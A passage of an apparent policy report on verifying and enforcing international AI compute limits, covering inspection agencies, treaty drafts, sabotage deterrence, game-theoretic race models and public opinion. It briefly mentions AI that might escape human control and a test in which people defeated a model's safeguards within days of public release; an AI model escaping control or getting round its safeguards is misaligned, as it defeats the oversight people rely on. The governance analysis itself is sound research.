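The IAEA does by far the most routine work, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* It can also start a special inspection when it judges its information insufficient, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). In 1993 the agency demanded one in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave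 the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board can report such a refusal to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a response.

The OPCW has stronger formal powers, since a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory and the target has no right to refuse. Yet Baker and colleagues, citing a 2021 account, report that nobody has ever conducted such an inspection. The CTBTO can't inspect sites until its treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by the United States and China, among others. Its monitoring network of 337 facilities operates anyway, using methods such as recording ground vibrations and sampling the air for radioactive particles.

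Several of these methods would work for AI. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari compares a chip registry to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and controls on the chip supply chain to limits on uranium enrichment. The OPCW sorts chemicals by risk and controls the ingredients of weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this a strong analogy for controlling compute. The CTBTO shows that a monitoring network can begin before states have agreed to inspections.

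Ansari also compares power monitoring to the environmental samples that IAEA inspectors take, but this comparison is weaker. Inspectors can learn what a plant did years ago from a speck of enriched uranium, but a chip keeps no record of even a recent training run once its owner has erased the memory. Inspectors of AI would therefore depend much more on records made during training.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out three more difficulties. Unlike the nerve agent sarin, AI chips have civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove a breach unless their owner had to declare them and didn't. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even so, 100 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost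 $50 million a year, far less than a large data centre costs.

An agency would also take time to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says the IAEA didn't agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The paper suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a more basic objection to copying the IAEA, which is that governments don't agree about the dangers of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons after 1945.

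### Inspections that no state has to request

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposed a new agency that would organise its work with industry as the OPCW does but rely on constant monitoring like the CTBTO. It would have three layers:

- A global network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that data centres volunteered.
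- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a member state.
- Certain anomalies in computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

With an automatic trigger, no country would have to accuse another. According to the proposal, formal challenge inspections have gone unused when the suspected violator had a powerful patron. A small country that accused a close partner of the United States or China might lose trade or military support, so it would have good reason to keep quiet even with strong evidence.

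The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Because even the larger treaties used an institution less than half the time, these figures support one for a universal treaty less strongly than the proposal suggests. Based on the same figures, a treaty between only the United States and China would probably follow MIRI's model of mutual inspection.

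Deciding what should count as an anomaly would be hard. Kimpson's power monitor, described earlier, raised false alarms at a rate that would produce about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips, but MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. An automatic trigger would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence, such as a gap in chip records and unexplained power use at the same site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the trigger for later work.

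A state determined to cheat could also interfere with the data, because it controls its own power grid and wouldn't report readings from an undeclared site. An automatic trigger gives inspectors only a legal right to enter. A powerful state could still refuse them entry, although its refusal would then be on record without another government having to accuse it.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO

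None of the new multilateral bodies on AI carries out this kind of oversight. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, was set up to give governments evidence. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel can assess research on AI but has no power to enter a data centre.

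The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that month, is a forum for discussion and has no inspectors either. It gives every government an equal seat under a mandate from the General Assembly (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes the dialogue as the way to turn the panel's evidence into direction for policymakers. In written submissions before the meeting, governments put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments may therefore judge a new agency by how it helps them build that capacity.

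On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed, in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). In November, China became the first country to ratify it, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported.

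SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for WAICO: helping members develop AI skills and gain access to the technology, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. None of these includes inspections. SESEC counts 37 members, and The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country signed the agreement at its founding.

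WAICO's council can create new working groups, so it could in principle discuss verification. But its members may have other priorities. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An agency that enforced a compute limit would sometimes have to deny that access.

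### A suspected breach, step by step

Suppose the United States and China have adopted MIRI's draft, and American analysts notice that a supposed cold store in China draws a steady 10 megawatts. That is enough for about 10,000 H100s. The case would proceed as follows:

1. **Anomaly.** Cold stores also use power around the clock, so the analysts look for other evidence. They find unusual cooling equipment in satellite images and a gap in the records of a nearby chip supplier.
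2. **Clarification.** The United States notifies China, the council and the head of the technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because AI changes quickly.
3. **Inspection.** If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the council for a challenge inspection. Should both members agree, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must approve the inspectors, whom the technical body selects from lists prepared in advance.
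4. **Finding.** The inspectors count the chips and compare them with China's declaration. They don't have to prove what the chips were doing, because an undeclared cluster larger than 16 H100s is a breach by itself. This matters because the operators could erase their files long before the inspectors arrived.
5. **Response.** The council can order more monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

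If the council took two days to decide, inspectors would enter about eight days after the first notice. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than three times MIRI's ceiling for a training run but only 3.5 per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could therefore interrupt a very large run but might arrive too late to prevent a smaller one.

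China could also block the case without hiding anything. It could veto the inspection, or allow it and then presumably veto the finding, since council decisions need consensus. The United States would have the same power if it were the suspect. Under the universal draft, eight votes could order the inspection and a majority could declare a breach. An automatic trigger like Uppsala's would remove the vote on whether to inspect, but somebody would still have to vote on what the inspection found.

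### Chips, sanctions and force

The mildest penalties are extra inspections and tighter limits on how a violator uses its chips. A stronger penalty is to stop selling it chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues would generally deny these to countries outside the agreement anyway. But the chips a country already has will last for years, so cutting off supply would limit its next project more than its current one. If the country complied, ordering it to hand over hardware would work faster.

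Sanctions can include trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Their record against nuclear programmes is mixed. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in a deal that lifted most UN sanctions, whereas North Korea continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions imposed after its 2006 nuclear test. Neither case shows what would happen if the United States and China sanctioned each other, since each has far more economic power than Iran or North Korea and could retaliate.

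Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", which may include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may act if it has credible evidence that someone anywhere is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. Its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

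Scher and colleagues argue that states might use force in such an emergency anyway, and that clear rules would deter cheating and make abuse less likely. Their precedents are Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

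The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model isn't an armed attack, and the danger might be years away or never come. A country outside the agreement wouldn't have consented to its rules on force.

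The draft's standard of evidence could also be too low. Under its presumption about unauthorised training, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, although dozens of existing models used more. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing such a project, but the state that wants to act is the first to judge whether it does. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and if the United States or China carried it out, that country could probably veto any criticism. A safer version might require independent inspectors to confirm the breach before anyone used force, though this would slow the response.

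### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others or might escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each country would hold back from such projects because it would expect this response.

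The threats would escalate. A rival would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe states can already do many of these things. They want governments to make clear in advance which projects would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

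Critics doubt that sabotage can work like nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that the line a rival must not cross is much less clear than a nuclear attack, and that sabotage is much less certain to succeed. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that a government might fail to notice a dangerous project, or might mistake a harmless one for a threat and attack it.

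A treaty could reduce some of these problems. A numerical limit would tell both sides what was forbidden, and inspections could clear up a false suspicion before anyone acted on it. On the other hand, governments that expected sabotage might hide and fortify their data centres, which would make inspection harder. (The next section considers whether such threats would keep states to an agreement.)

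### How the limits would be relaxed

A government deciding whether to accept these rules would want to know how they would end. Finke examined eight treaties and treaty systems, including the main nuclear agreements and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been met. Most only set out how a country may leave.

Conditions for relaxing an AI agreement are hard to write in advance. The parties might raise the compute limit once a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a case in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the test opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A rule based on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early. The parties could instead require a period without serious AI accidents, but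 someone who wanted to keep the limits could then cause an accident on purpose.

Finke proposes giving a new organisation five years to work out the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would then need the parties' approval, so that the organisation couldn't impose rules that some members thought too lax or too strict. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

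Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they accepted binding cuts. Finke puts the limits first because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

The rules for leaving early differ sharply between the proposals:

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
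| Notice to withdraw | Four months | Twelve months |
| Chips of a departing state | No special rule | Removed from the country or destroyed |
| After withdrawal | No special rule | Force remains possible |

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. If no outsider could catch up, Finke wouldn't include a right to withdraw. Scher and colleagues worry more about members that leave to race, so they would make a departing country give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment first. That would make leaving much safer for everyone else, but a government might refuse to sign an agreement that it could leave only by giving up its AI industry.

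The two plans also favour opposite sides in a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire, while under MIRI's, a country that wanted to keep the limits could veto any increase indefinitely. Negotiators could compromise by letting the compute limit rise in small, scheduled steps unless a majority voted to stop the next one, but a majority vote would require a council with members besides the United States and China.

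## Whether states would join and keep to an agreement

Inspectors and penalties matter only if governments agree to them. A government will probably sign an agreement only if it expects to do better under shared limits than in an unrestricted race, and if it trusts its rival to keep to those limits. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when both conditions are likely to be met.

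### When restraint is worth choosing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either works at a baseline pace or races by spending less on safety. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets *B*. If either country races, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival races has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than one half.

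Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 per cent. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that races alone expects 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − *c* = 80 − *c*. A country's payoffs for a low and a high estimate of the danger are:

| What the two countries do | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
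| It races, rival holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back, rival races | 30 | 10 |

When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (70 against 60) or races (50 against 30). Both therefore race and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both held back.

When *c* is 30, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Holding back is now better if the rival also holds back (60 against 50), but racing is still better if the rival races (30 against 10). The game becomes a stag hunt when *c* rises above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 in this example.

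Countries in a stag hunt can still end up racing if they don't trust each other. With *c* at 30, a country can expect to do better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back too. With *c* at 50, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. Verification and talks can both provide some of that confidence. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the US–China dialogue as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement.

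The AI race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for the threshold. Let mutual restraint be worth zero, winning be worth *W* and a catastrophe be worth −*D*. If racing has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, a country that races alone expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is below zero when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). A government that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer mutual restraint once the risk passes 10 per cent. If it thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

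But Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger. If Washington put *c* at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington would race because it expected this. Chan (2026) suggests in *China is scared of AI* that the two countries see the danger differently. Chinese companies have less computing power and think self-improving AI is a long way off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Chan asks why they would slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon.

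According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Chan has also said that Beijing expects Chinese industry to catch up quickly even if the United States gets there first, just as it caught up in smartphones and electric cars. This expectation makes restraint easier for China because it has less to fear from coming second.

Governments could also reduce the loss from coming second by agreeing to share the benefits of AI. In the example, raising *B* from 20 to 70 would cut the temptation to race from 20 to 7.5, and a danger of only 10 would then be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

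Nuclear weapons may limit what the winner of an AI race could gain. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea's small arsenal protects it from countries with vastly larger economies. To overcome this, an AI leader would need to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a near-perfect defence, and Fearon thinks neither is likely. His argument applies better to invasion than to economic dominance. War on the Rocks, a US publication on national security, says some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may give neither side that reason for restraint.

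### How likely detection must be

After signing, a government may still be tempted to cheat. Suppose undetected cheating gains it *G*, detection costs it *L*, and the chance of detection is *d*. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, so it doesn't pay when:

*d* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the chance of detection must exceed 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. If the cheater hopes for a decisive advantage worth 160, the chance of detection must exceed 80 per cent. The threshold is also 80 per cent if the gain stays at 10 but the expected loss falls to 2.5, perhaps because the cheater can veto any penalty. Better inspections therefore can't fully make up for a weak response.

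False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a government that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If an honest country had a 5 per cent chance of suffering the same loss of 40, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 20 to 24 per cent.

More monitoring makes violations easier to detect, but governments may refuse it. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the monitored country's security. In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where striking this balance is nearly impossible, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would probably need to see algorithms and training data. The network gateways and reruns described earlier are meant to avoid such disclosure.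 If they work, the dead zone would be smaller than Vaynman and Volpe think, but rival states have not yet used them with each other.

### Detection before breakout

Detecting a breach, even with certainty, is useless unless there is time to respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The time a cheater needs to gain that advantage is called the breakout time.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why delays in detecting cheating matter. In its model, two companies can each keep pace with safety research or race ahead of it. If the safe pace is a quarter of full speed and a rival takes six months to notice cheating, the cheater gains a lead of 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 months of full-speed progress, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

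Fudenberg and Koh model restraint among profit-seeking companies and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, when the danger is low, the companies can't sustain restraint however quickly they detect cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if they detect cheating quickly enough, and when the danger is very high, it can last however long detection takes. Racing is also a stable outcome in all three cases, so even good monitoring doesn't guarantee restraint. They suggest using embedded evaluators to detect cheating sooner.

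Fast progress in training efficiency shortens the breakout time. Suppose a model that would give a cheater a decisive advantage takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. As calculated earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 230 days. If inspectors took 60 days to find the site and governments took another 30 to stop the work, they would stop it 140 days before training finished. But if the compute needed fell threefold each year, then a year later the same site would need only 77 days, less than the 90 days needed to find and stop it. The margin would disappear after about ten months, or about five if efficiency improved twice as fast.

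Completing one training run might not give a country a decisive advantage, so the true breakout time could be much longer. The AI Futures Project estimated a breakout time of more than a decade for Plan A, though a halt would probably shorten it.

Fast progress also weakens the threat of later punishment, because governments that expect the race to end soon have less reason to protect a long-term relationship. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds the transformative AI. Until then, both earn ordinary returns from their existing systems. With *c* at 10 and a 10 per cent chance that the race ends in a given round, mutual restraint holds if it brings each country at least 1.1 more in ordinary returns per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 10.

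### What earlier treaties suggest

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of battleships. It had no inspectors, so navies relied on official declarations, attachés and spies. Italy and Japan built some cruisers above the treaty's weight limit, but the bigger failure was Japan's open withdrawal, for which it gave two years' notice in 1934. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed.

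The R Street Institute argues that obeying the naval limits left Japan's rivals at a disadvantage. Even if it did, they had time to recover, because the battleship *Yamato* took four years to build and the US Congress funded a much larger fleet in that time. A country that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact might need only weeks for a large training run. The naval case therefore supports MIRI's demand that a country give up its chips before it leaves.

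The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and the R Street Institute notes that South Africa and Iraq also ran secret programmes. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the real cause until 1992. Other governments suspected a violation much earlier but couldn't prove it. Their problem is closer to that of policing secret research on algorithms than to that of policing large training runs.

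START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is more encouraging. The two countries exchanged data on their missiles and bombers and allowed short-notice inspections. The United States and Russia met START's final limits in 2001 and those of its successor, New START, in 2018. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START's term ended in February 2026.

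START shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks for years, even after one of them has cheated. The Soviet Union had violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. War on the Rocks likewise argues that arms control does not require good relations. But missiles are large and slow to build, and hiding a few would have given a country little advantage over an opponent that could still retaliate. A hidden AI project might give a country a much larger advantage, so an AI agreement would need a higher chance of detecting violations or a harsher penalty for them.

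The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Countries report their own production and trade, while scientists measure the gases in the atmosphere. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after about 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

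Several years of delay didn't ruin the Montreal Protocol, because the ozone layer changes slowly. A delay that long would ruin an AI agreement, and other countries can't detect a secret training run by measuring the atmosphere, as they can with CFC emissions. The protocol is more useful as an example of how to persuade countries to join. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid developing countries to switch to other chemicals. Access to chips and AI services could be a similar incentive, though manufacturers could replace CFCs more easily than a government could replace frontier AI.

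### What the public wants

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

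Other polls show that rivalry with China complicates this. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. An agreement that slowed both countries could satisfy the first wish and possibly the second. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans consider US leadership in AI extremely or very important. Three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think the United States is.

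Support for a halt also looks substantial. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, just under two-thirds of US adults backed an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. But respondents weren't asked whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

Polls suggest that Chinese people are much more enthusiastic about AI, but the questions were not the same. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites an unnamed survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese people said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and services, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. It also cites an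 Edelman survey in which 86 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

These figures can't show whether Chinese people would support an agreement, because someone can enjoy AI products and still want limits on the most powerful models. High trust in the government might make it easier for Beijing to sign one, but it also makes public pressure less likely to force Beijing to negotiate.

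### How a lead affects the bargain

A lead makes restraint cheaper for the leader but less attractive to the follower. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. With a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas show how costly a loss of control must be before each country pauses. The figures below express that cost as a multiple of the value of winning safely:

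| Decision | Equal countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leader joins a mutual pause | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Follower joins a mutual pause | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |

If the cost is 2, equal countries could both pause, but a country well behind would keep racing while the leader paused. This counts against McGuire's plan to widen the US lead before seeking an agreement. But the model leaves out his main argument, that China might accept limits in return for limits on a much stronger United States. It also treats the race as a single decision by two governments that know how far apart they are.

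According to the model, the United States should be the more eager of the two to pause, but Trump has treated the US lead as a reason not to. He may think a loss of control is unlikely, or he may value winning much more than the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues also note that a government facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interests.

Even if the United States and China both wanted an agreement, each would hold out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes this as a trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best deal. The United States would want limits that preserved its lead, while China would want room to catch up.

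Reducing the disadvantage of finishing second could also help. In the model, cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent would lower the cost at which the follower would join a pause from 3.6 to 2.2. Giving China access to advanced chips in monitored data centres might have a similar effect, but it would also reduce the US lead, which Trump has said he won't give up.
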